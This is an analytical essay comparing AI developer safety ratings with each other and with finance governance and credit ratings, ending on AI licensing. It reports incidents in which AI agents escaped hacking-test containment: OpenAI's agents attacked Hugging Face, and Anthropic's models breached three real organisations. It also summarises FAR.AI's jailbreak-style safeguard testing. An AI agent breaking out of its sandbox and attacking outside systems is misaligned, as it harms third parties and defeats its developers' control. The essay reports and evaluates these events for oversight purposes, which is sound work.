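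FLI's reviewers could also choose their own weights within the domain. Based on SaferAI's marks, a reviewer who cared mainly about risk treatment would have preferred Google DeepMind. The D- grades for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud show that the reviewers did not always stay within the frameworks, so a small difference in scope remains. A reviewer impressed by Google DeepMind's research could have read its vague promises more charitably.

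The winter grades are consistent with a rater effect, in which reviewers let a general impression of a company guide their grades in every domain. When the grades are converted to points, Google DeepMind led Meta by 1.0 on frameworks and by an average of 1.0 across the other five domains. Reviewers could also have produced this pattern by judging each domain separately and finding Google DeepMind better in all of them. Individual reviewers' grades would help distinguish the two explanations, but FLI keeps those confidential.

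By Summer 2026 the panel's order was the same as SaferAI's except that Google DeepMind and Meta had switched places, and the gap between those two had shrunk to a third of a letter grade. The documents had changed and two of the winter reviewers had left, so the similar order does not necessarily mean that the panel had adopted SaferAI's view. FLI credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework, and Meta with giving more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats.

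Anthropic's framework had changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company justified its February 2026 rewrite mainly by arguing that the level of risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Anthropic last updated its policy page on 26 May 2026, eight days before FLI stopped collecting evidence. SaferAI's 34% and FLI's B- are therefore based on quite different texts. FLI's panel raised the company's grade from C+ to B-, although FLI recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing. FLI lists commitments to outside audits as part of the company's progress, and these may have outweighed the retreat for some reviewers.

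The winter comparison is more useful because the texts were so similar. It suggests that SaferAI and FLI would still disagree about Google DeepMind if they rated exactly the same things, though it can't show by how much.

### Shared evidence

The ratings also agree partly because the raters use each other's work. The Future of Life Institute borrows from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and it takes two of its safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that produces the transparency index. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch in noting that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in an earlier draft of xAI's framework.

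FLI and AI Lab Watch both rate Google DeepMind far above Meta, and both give it credit for research that Stein-Perlman had catalogued. Where both rely on that catalogue, their agreement should count as only one piece of evidence.

FLI's ranking stays the same without the safety frameworks domain, the part of its index that FLI built from SaferAI's work. With that domain removed from the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic scores about 2.6 points, OpenAI 2.2 to 2.3, Google DeepMind about 2.0, Meta about 1.2 and xAI 0.5 to 0.6. The correlation of 0.9 therefore doesn't depend on that domain.

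All four raters also rely heavily on what companies publish, a more general kind of dependence that is harder to remove. A company that publishes more gives each of them more to reward. AI Lab Watch and the Stanford index put these five companies in the same order, which may largely reflect how much each company discloses. SaferAI scores only frameworks, partly to guard against this problem, and it departs furthest from the other raters on Google DeepMind.

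Shared evidence also limits the benefit of combining ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores carry useful information, particularly about stock returns, even though the agencies disagree. Averaging several noisy ratings can bring out such information if the raters make different mistakes. But if they all accept the same inaccurate system card, the average will repeat the mistake and make it look better supported.

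### Do the ratings complement one another?

Stelling and colleagues write that these assessments "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. This is largely right for the overall scores. A company can test its models carefully but promise little about future ones, as Google DeepMind seems to do. SaferAI's score of 20% is more relevant to what the company has committed to do, while FLI's risk assessment grade and AI Lab Watch are more relevant to what it has done.

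The claim is weaker for the safety frameworks themselves. SaferAI scores Meta's framework about the same as Google DeepMind's, but FLI's Winter 2025 edition grades it a full letter lower. Both raters judged how well each framework sets out the company's risk management, under the same four headings, so a reader can't simply accept both results. They could be reconciled if SaferAI measures whether commitments exist and FLI's panel measures whether those commitments are good, but then neither score alone would show whose framework is better, which is what most readers would want to know.

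Raters should also be careful about defending disagreements by saying that their ratings measure different things, because this can excuse almost any disagreement. If every difference were explained this way, comparing two ratings could never show that one was wrong. A fairer test would give FLI's reviewers the same frameworks and SaferAI's 65 criteria, hide the company names as far as possible, and compare their marks with SaferAI's item by item. Any remaining disagreements would come from differences in judgement.

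Requiring all raters to use a single method would remove the visible disagreement without settling who was right. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose doing this for ESG ratings, arguing that it would lock in an imperfect measure and make that measure easier for companies to manipulate. In a later summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome to predict. The AI ratings have the same problem. If two raters disagree about Google DeepMind, there is no agreed event, comparable to a borrower's default, that would prove either of them wrong.

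## Whether high-rated companies behave better

There is no agreed event that would prove a rating wrong, so any check has to use rougher signs of how companies behave. Researchers have counted how many promises companies can show they kept, and have attacked models to test their safeguards. Both kinds of evidence mostly match the ratings' order, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but neither covers many companies. A simple count of serious incidents in 2026 would suggest that higher-rated companies behave worse, but the reasons for that result make such counts a poor test.

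### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models, to protect unreleased model weights and to report what their models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024.

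Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They used only what companies had published themselves, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. One indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection got the point, which required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

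The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The figures differ only because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets zero in the text and full marks in the tables.

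Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 marks. If both had given points at random at the study's average rate, they would have agreed on about half. Agreement was higher for Stanford's transparency index, at 89.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vaguely worded commitments. For example, it is hard to judge whether a company has "protected children" when nobody has defined what that requires.

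A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

Companies earned other points too easily. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a constructive step even if they also undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

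The researchers rejected some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but the researchers required sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. The study is therefore stricter than a company's self-assessment, but it measures documented steps and can't show how well companies carried them out.

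### How the study compares with the ratings

Eight of the sixteen companies also appear in SaferAI's ratings, and four appear in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index. The third column below counts only the 12 indicators most closely related to catastrophic risk, which cover attacking models to find flaws, sharing information about risks, securing model weights and rewarding outsiders who report problems.

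| Company | Wang and colleagues, total | Safety and security points, out of 12 | SaferAI, 2025 paper | FLI, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 11 | 33% | 2.31 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11 | 34% | 2.67 |
| Google | 77% | 7 | 20% | 2.08 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 8 | 18% | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 6 | 18% | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | 6 | 21% | 1.10 |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 3 | 16% | Not rated |
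| Cohere | 43% | 2 | 8% | Not rated |

The companies rank in the same order as in FLI's ratings, except that OpenAI is first and Anthropic second, one point behind. Anthropic scored zero on the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, which covers matters such as cancer detection and job training, so its second place has little to do with safety.

The rank correlation with SaferAI's scores is about 0.86 across the eight companies. A random order would match this well less than 1% of the time, so this is stronger evidence than the five-company comparisons between ratings.

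Some companies publish more about everything, but this can't fully explain why the White House study's scores match SaferAI's. If it did, the study's scores should also match Stanford's transparency index, which also relies on disclosure and shares an author, Kevin Klyman, with the study. Across the six companies that both scored, the correlation is about -0.3. IBM comes first in the transparency index and last of the six in the White House study. The index's later date doesn't explain the mismatch, because the correlation is also negative with its 2024 scores.

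Size and money might explain any link between ratings and conduct. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, and average 74%, while the other ten average 41%. A large company with a big policy staff can run more tests, write a longer framework and document both. The comparison also can't show that a good rating predicts good conduct, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before SaferAI published the scores in the table. Testing that would require rating companies first and then tracking their conduct.

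### The incidents of summer 2026

FLI stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition on 3 June 2026, so incidents that came to light afterwards could not have affected the grades.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a hacking test and should have been isolated from the outside world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its model training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging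 Face* (2026).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Breakouts during tests at Meta and Google also became public after FLI's deadline.

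These are the companies that FLI ranks first to fourth. The incidents alone don't show that a high rating is a bad sign, because a count doesn't account for how often each company was exposed to the danger. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 hacking tests and loses control of one in 2,000, while another runs 200 and loses control of one in 100. The first has more incidents, five compared with two, even though the second loses control twenty times as often per test.

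Capability matters too, because an agent that can't break into a well-defended network won't do so by accident. A company that doesn't test for hacking, or doesn't disclose incidents, will also have a clean record. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades on risk assessment because they offered little to assess. But lower-rated companies do sometimes disclose incidents. FLI recorded an earlier case in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission, and its reviewers thought the company had handled it properly.

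Detection speed is a fairer measure than the number of incidents. OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack ended, and only after the victim had gone public. Anthropic disclosed its first breach about three months after it happened. The two companies shared the top grade for risk assessment, and neither delay reflects well on them.

Part of the reason may be that none of that grade's six indicators covers whether the company can keep a test contained. FLI puts its indicator for internal monitoring and control under existential safety, where both companies got a D+, a grade that fits the incidents much better.

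### The same attacks on four models

An outside tester can avoid the problem of unequal exposure by giving every company's model the same test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, did this for four models and ranked them by how well their safeguards resisted attempts to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tied for first, Google's came third and xAI's came last.

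FLI and SaferAI both rank these four companies in an order consistent with FAR.AI's results. Because two models tied for first, a random ranking would fit one time in twelve, so the match could be luck. But it is more independent evidence than agreement between two ratings would be, because FAR.AI attacked the models itself instead of relying on the companies' system cards.

The two leading models resisted every attack, while some attacks succeeded against Google's and xAI's. FLI's Summer 2026 edition rates Google DeepMind close to OpenAI and far above xAI, whereas SaferAI rates it near xAI and well below OpenAI. SaferAI's ratings matched the attack results more closely, although it had assessed only the companies' frameworks. This slightly supports treating vague promises as a warning sign.

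FAR.AI's results are only limited evidence, because it tested one model from each company and one part of risk management. A developer could block misuse well and still guard its model weights badly or punish employees who complain. FAR.AI also cautions that resisting its attacks does not certify a model as secure.

### Whether pledges last

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge is the most important test so far of whether a framework's promises last. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if those measures weren't ready.

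Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding.

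Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The old policy also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger a costly pause.

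Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Its old policy had required, at a higher threshold, protection against theft of model weights by governments. The new policy instead recommends this protection for the whole industry. In exchange, the company promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding.

Critics reply that conditional promises help to create the race they were designed for, because if every company will pause only when its competitors do, none will. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, accept that competition is a real problem, but point out that a company that stopped work would signal danger more credibly than any report could. They also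 think Anthropic's argument obliges it to push harder for regulation than it has.

Williams and Freund still preferred an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic, but it raises a problem for anyone who scores frameworks. SaferAI gives credit for firm wording and has no way to mark down a firm promise that informed readers don't believe.

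Anthropic has also changed wording that attracts less attention. Under version 2.2, a model reached one threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under version 3.0, it had to be able to compress two years of AI progress into one. By version 3.4, in July 2026, the threshold applied if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that probably included automation. The latest test is more precise, but outsiders trying to hold Anthropic to the threshold would have had to follow three versions of it in five months.

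Other leading companies have also retreated. FLI's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since said they support being able to slow or pause development, but only if rivals in several countries stop at the same time. FLI notes that the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

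The four companies that weakened their pledges are again FLI's top four, which shows that a good score for a commitment gives little assurance that the commitment will last. Low-rated companies aren't necessarily more reliable, since DeepSeek and Mistral have no framework and so had no pledge to weaken.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once prohibited military use, and all reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still kept a narrower limit. Citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Its willingness to lose the contract is better evidence of its character than anything written in its framework. But when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran, he said he did not know how the system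 had been used.

After the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches, both companies paused some of their work for weeks, even though they had already weakened their promises to do so. These partial pauses came after harm had happened, whereas the old pledges were meant to prevent it. Still, the companies showed more caution than their frameworks alone would have suggested.

xAI's case is simpler. Despite its promise to share test results, it released Grok 4 without a model card, and the model exceeded the hacking thresholds in an earlier draft of xAI's framework. FLI's reviewers later found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, which would make the thresholds close to meaningless.

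xAI's conduct is consistent with its low ratings. Both FLI's latest edition and SaferAI rank it last of the five companies they both cover. FLI's ranking is weaker evidence that ratings track conduct, because its reviewers grade what companies do and could have marked xAI down for this behaviour directly. SaferAI scored only xAI's framework, so its low score is a more useful sign that a weak document can accompany weak practice.

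### Whether ratings change what companies do

Whistleblowing policies provide the case with the clearest timeline. In the summer 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI for not publishing their whistleblowing policies. That July AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, began a campaign called Publish Your Policies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a forum post making the same demand, cites FLI's index as evidence. FLI's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that by November Anthropic had said in its survey answers that it planned to publish more soon. Anthropic did so in December.

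The timing is consistent with the index having had an effect, but it was not the only pressure. AIWI had been lobbying companies publicly and privately, and in September California's governor had signed Senate Bill 53, which protects AI whistleblowers. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that Anthropic appeared to have acted without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. That does not rule out indirect pressure, which included AIWI's own campaign.

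Google DeepMind and xAI received the same criticism and still had no public policy as of FLI's Summer 2026 edition, although Google DeepMind had described its policy in the survey. One unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. A bad mark may therefore help persuade a company that is already willing to publish, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

OpenAI's case shows how easily people could credit a rating with a change it didn't cause. The company published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before FLI's first index appeared. The more likely cause was a public dispute that summer over agreements that seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators.

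Ratings may have more influence through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index that scores technology companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. FLI's part in the whistleblowing campaign looks similar.

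The clearest measured effect of ratings is on disclosure. Companies gained an average of 9.7 points in Stanford's transparency index after seeing their draft scores. They did so within a single round of scoring, far too quickly for most of them to have changed how they build models. A company can similarly raise its framework score by adding paragraphs, without changing its conduct.

Anthropic's new whistleblowing policy illustrates how hard it is to tell whether high-rated companies behave better. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the document but pointed out that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had not published the policies that cover other misconduct. The company does commit to monitoring and to internal and external reviews of how well the whistleblowing policy works, but it doesn't specify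 what they would measure.

A well-written whistleblowing policy can also do harm if the company handles reports badly, because an employee who trusts it and reports internally could be more exposed to retaliation than one who distrusts it. AIWI cites figures from the American securities regulator showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many people report anonymously and how often retaliation follows. Companies would find those figures harder to improve by rewriting a policy, and raters could compare them from year to year.

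## What happened when regulators relied on ratings in finance

Raters of AI companies can check their grades against only a few years of conduct. Finance has a much longer record, with thousands of rated companies and outcomes that anyone can count, such as bankruptcies, lawsuits and corrected accounts. It also shows what can happen when governments write private ratings into law.

### Governance ratings put to the test

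After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s, several firms began selling corporate governance ratings to investors. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), claimed that its ratings could have helped some investors avoid the losses at both companies. In *Rating the ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) examined such claims and concluded that the ratings did not give shareholders useful information.

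Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008) describe the test in the working paper *Rating the Ratings*. They compared the ratings that four firms had given American companies by the end of 2005 with what happened to those companies over roughly the next two years. Each firm covered between 1,565 and 6,714 companies. The outcomes included earnings restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published), shareholder class-action lawsuits, and several measures of financial performance. They ran the tests with and without controls for factors such as company size, in case a rating only reflected those.

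ISS combined about 64 variables by formula, much as SaferAI does with its criteria. Analysts at The Corporate Library used their own judgement to give grades from A to F, much like the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) panel. GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) recorded hundreds of yes-or-no items. Unlike the others, Audit Integrity looked mainly for signs of misleading accounting in companies' financial statements.

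| Rater | Did higher-rated companies have fewer restatements? | Fewer lawsuits? | Better stock returns for their risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | No | No | No |
| GMI | Yes | Only with controls | No |
| The Corporate Library | No | Only without controls | Yes, but not in every test |
| Audit Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the positive results were mostly weak. GMI's rating was the best predictor of restatements. Of 1,489 companies with a GMI rating, 108 later restated their earnings. A statistical model that used only ordinary financial data flagged 98 companies as likely to restate, and 11 of them did. With GMI's rating added, the model flagged 240, and 28 of them did. It caught more restatements mostly because it flagged more companies, since the share of correct warnings rose only from 11.2% to 11.7%. Predicting that no company would restate would have been correct for 93% of the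 companies. Daines and colleagues point out that an investor might still accept many false alarms to avoid one bad company.

Companies that ISS rated highly faced more lawsuits, but this link disappeared once the researchers added controls. The AI incidents of summer 2026 involved FLI's four highest-rated companies, and this apparent link between high ratings and incidents may be similarly misleading.

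The raters also disagreed with each other. The correlation between ISS's and GMI's ratings was 0.48, but for the other five pairs of raters it was close to zero. *Who's watching the watchdogs?* (Bandler and Burke, 2008) reports that Pfizer got a perfect 100 from ISS and a D from The Corporate Library, while Lockheed Martin got 9.5 out of 10 from GMI and an F from The Corporate Library.

The raters objected that the study was too short and used only a limited part of their data. An ISS lawyer called the ratings "a tool, not a talisman". Rich Leggett, who ran the governance business at ISS's parent company, RiskMetrics, told Governance Intelligence (*Much ado about nothing*, 2008) that the firm had never designed its rating to predict anything. Larcker replied that he didn't know what use the scores were if they weren't predictive. Leggett's claim is also hard to reconcile with what ISS had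 said about Enron.

RiskMetrics dropped the rating in 2010. According to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010), the replacement rated companies in four categories and had no single governance score. It also no longer gave companies extra credit when their directors took ISS courses.

Later evidence is more favorable to the ratings. Guest and Nerino (2019), in *Do Corporate Governance Ratings Change Investor Expectations?*, studied 18,911 changes in ISS ratings and found that a company's shares fell by an average of 1.14% after a downgrade. Upgrades had no clear effect. When Guest and Nerino pooled upgrades with downgrades, they could reproduce Daines, Gow and Larcker's earlier finding of no significant price effect. Shares also fell after downgrades when the company's governance hadn't changed, which suggests that investors were reacting to ISS's analysis and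 not just to a reminder of information they already had. The falls in price show that investors took the downgrades seriously, but they don't show that investors were right to do so.

Audit Integrity's results were also lopsided. The tenth of companies it rated lowest later earned about 0.86% a month less than expected for their risk, while the top tenth earned 0.21% more. Ratings may be better at identifying bad companies than at ranking good ones. If the same is true of AI, xAI's low grades deserve more attention than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

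AI ratings share the main weakness of the governance ratings. Both reward structures and policies before anyone has shown that these prevent harm. Companies can also gain points by making formal changes. ISS once cut Intel's score sharply because a director on Intel's nominating committee belonged to a law firm that had worked for the company, and the score rose sharply again when the director moved to a different committee. Walter Gangl, a former corporate secretary, complained to Governance Intelligence that he and his colleagues spent far too much time improving their scores instead of their governance.

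The AI ratings are more consistent with each other than the governance ratings were, at least in how they rank the few companies they have in common. But nobody can repeat the Stanford test on them, because they cover too few companies. About 7% of the companies in GMI's sample restated their earnings. Even if AI catastrophes were as common, FLI's nine companies would together average fewer than one over a similar period.

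### Credit ratings with the force of law

Credit ratings grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Like governance ratings, they began as something nobody had to use. John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals.

*Statement of Lawrence J. White* (White, 2009), testimony to a Senate committee, describes how regulators wrote ratings into their rules. In 1936, American bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds rated "speculative" in "recognized rating manuals". State insurance regulators later tied the capital an insurer needed to the ratings of its bonds, and federal pension regulators took a similar approach in the 1970s.

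In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, did much the same for securities firms. White says the SEC worried that a bogus agency might sell top grades to anyone. It therefore accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", and immediately gave that status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. At the end of 2000 no other agency had it. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, shows that staff had privately doubted the ratings' reliability and had argued for using market prices instead.

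In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, Partnoy (1999) argued that such rules had turned ratings into "regulatory licenses". If the law lets money market funds buy only highly rated bonds, a company that wants to sell bonds to those funds must get a high rating. The agency can charge for that rating even if the company and the funds both think it is uninformative. By then the agencies had switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds, so they were being paid by the companies that wanted high ratings.

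Partnoy argued that a legal requirement to use ratings weakens the pressure on agencies to be accurate, because customers still need the ratings after they stop trusting them. The older view was that agencies depend on their reputations, so an agency that gets too many ratings wrong will lose its customers.

The agencies' defenders answer that ratings do track defaults. A study that Partnoy cites found that about 10% of bonds with Moody's top rating defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40% of those rated Ba, just below investment grade. The economic historian Richard Sylla thinks the agencies' analysts created a great deal of value and that the SEC's 1975 decision was a minor detail. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, replies that anyone who reads the news and follows market prices could publish ratings that correlate with defaults. He applies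 a harder test, which is whether ratings give investors new information.

Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the agencies gave very high ratings to securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to riskier borrowers. House prices stopped rising in mid-2006, defaults rose sharply, and the securities collapsed in value. Lehman Brothers still had investment-grade ratings on the day it filed for bankruptcy. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and found that some investors had been required to use their ratings.

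The rules' share of the blame is less clear. White faults the rules for making three rating agencies so central that their mistakes spread widely. But he notes that the agencies had charged issuers for three decades before serious trouble arose, and that many other people believed house prices could only go up. Without the rules, the agencies might have made the same mistake but done less damage.

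### What replaced the ratings

In 1999 Partnoy proposed deleting the references to ratings and using credit spreads instead. A credit spread is the extra interest that investors demand for holding a given bond instead of a safe one. Congress adopted the first half of his proposal in 2010, when Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute standards they judged appropriate.

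Bank regulators did this most thoroughly. A bank must now determine for itself that a bond's issuer has "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments", and must examine large or complicated investments more closely. It can consult ratings and buy outside analysis, but it must also consider and document other evidence and make the final decision itself. Credit unions received similar guidance. The board of a money market fund must now decide that a security carries minimal credit risk, after considering the issuer's finances, access to cash, ability to survive a bad shock and competitive position. The old rule required 97% of a fund's securities to have a top short-term rating.

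References to ratings survived elsewhere. Partnoy found in 2017 that federal laws on highway and water projects still required investment-grade ratings, as did many state rules. The Federal Communications Commission had added a ratings requirement to a new rule in 2016. Dodd-Frank didn't apply to investors' own guidelines, and CalPERS, a California public pension fund, increased its reliance on ratings in 2015. From the signing of Dodd-Frank to January 2017, Moody's share price rose by about 355%, three times as much as the S&P 500.

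Partnoy calls this stickiness, meaning that once many people have built a measure into their rules and contracts, it is hard for any one of them to stop using it. This is plausible, but investors may also keep using ratings when no law requires it because they find them useful, and Moody's profits are consistent with both explanations.

There is a reasonable case for keeping ratings in some role. A small credit union can't employ a team of bond analysts, and a letter grade gives it and its supervisor a common starting point. Credit spreads also have problems. In the market panic of October 1998, Partnoy noted, bond markets fell sharply while most ratings stayed the same. He took this as proof that ratings were slow, but a rule tied to spreads could have forced institutions to sell at the worst moment. The bank rules seem a sensible compromise because they let a bank use a rating but not rely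 on it alone.

Credit ratings became corrupted mainly because companies paid for their own ratings and needed them to do business. Neither is true of AI ratings today. If a licensing authority required a minimum grade, AI companies would need ratings to do business, and they might soon start paying for them. The nonprofits that issue the ratings, which now rely on donations, would then have something valuable to sell, whether or not their grades had become more accurate.

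The few AI raters already draw on much of the same evidence, so they could all be wrong together, as the credit agencies were about housing. An authority that wanted to replace AI ratings would also have fewer alternatives than bank regulators did, because bonds have market prices and a long history of defaults, while nobody trades the risk that an AI developer will cause a catastrophe.

### Rules for the raters

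Regulators can also try to improve the raters. In *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, Partnoy (2009) told the SEC that removing every regulatory licence would be best but was unlikely soon, so he also wanted an independent oversight board and greater legal liability for the agencies. White disagreed about oversight because he thought detailed rules would raise costs, keep the agencies from changing their methods and protect existing firms from new competitors.

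Dodd-Frank created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to examine the agencies every year. Partnoy reports that by 2017 the Office had found numerous failures, many in the same mortgage-related areas as before the crisis. But it didn't disclose in its public reports which agency was responsible for which failure, so the offenders' reputations didn't suffer. He also cites Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, who found that ratings became less informative after the Act, with more false warnings. One explanation is that agencies became overcautious under greater scrutiny. That would support White, but Partnoy doubts that scrutiny was the cause.

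The European Union now regulates firms that sell ESG ratings, which often disagree with one another. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 has applied since 2 July 2026. A rater established in the EU needs authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, although small raters can use a lighter regime temporarily. Raters can choose their own methods, but the methods must be rigorous, systematic and justifiable, and raters must publish them along with their main assumptions. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one number must disclose the weight of each. It must also say whether the score concerns financial risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both.

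To limit conflicts of interest, the regulation bars a rater from selling consulting, audits or credit ratings through the same legal entity. It also requires safeguards where a rater's other business could influence its scores. It is too early to know whether ratings will improve under these rules.

Such conflicts don't always distort ratings. ISS rates companies and also sells them consulting. *Are Corporate Governance Ratings Biased?*, a preprint using data from 2013 to 2021, found no evidence that ISS's ratings favoured large companies, which are more likely to be consulting clients. The suggested reason is that ISS's analysts had little discretion and outsiders could check most of the inputs. Earlier research had found bias in ISS's advice on how shareholders should vote, which leaves analysts more discretion and is harder for outsiders to check.

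By that standard, Stanford's yes-or-no transparency index is the AI rating best protected against bias. FLI's panel is the most exposed, because its members choose their own weights and grade confidentially. SaferAI is in between, because it publishes its reasoning but rated a framework it had helped G42 write. European rules would push an ESG rater to separate advising companies from rating them.

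AI raters could adopt most of these practices voluntarily. FLI could publish how its reviewers weighted the evidence, and every rater could say prominently whether its score measures promises, disclosure or conduct. Compulsory authorisation would be riskier because there are only a few AI raters. A single unpaid researcher produced one of the most useful, AI Lab Watch, and would probably never have applied for authorisation.

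## Whether a rating could inform a decision on fitness for a licence

After the financial crisis, American bank regulators let banks keep consulting credit ratings but required them to reach their own conclusions. A government that licensed frontier AI developers would face a similar choice about how to use ratings of those developers. Refusing a licence can close a business, so the law usually expects an authority to justify a refusal with much more than a low rating.

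### What a fitness decision requires

British financial regulation is a useful model because it tests both a firm and the people who run it. A firm that wants to manage other people's investments, for example, needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it must meet minimum conditions on the location of its offices, its resources, its business model, its suitability and whether the FCA can supervise it effectively. It must meet every condition when it applies and for as long as it holds permission, so extra money can't make up for dishonest directors.

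The FCA's fit-and-proper test, *COND 2.5 Suitability*, requires a firm to be "a fit and proper person" in light of all the circumstances, including its connections, the complexity of its business and its record of complying with the FCA's requirements. The FCA also considers whether the firm's managers have adequate skills and experience, act with probity, and will run the business soundly and prudently. It can weigh these matters against each other, but only within the suitability condition.

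The FCA's conditions for banks and insurers leave out financial resources, because the Prudential Regulation Authority judges those. An AI licensing law could divide the work in the same way, with a security agency judging how well a developer protects its model weights and another body judging the developer's management.

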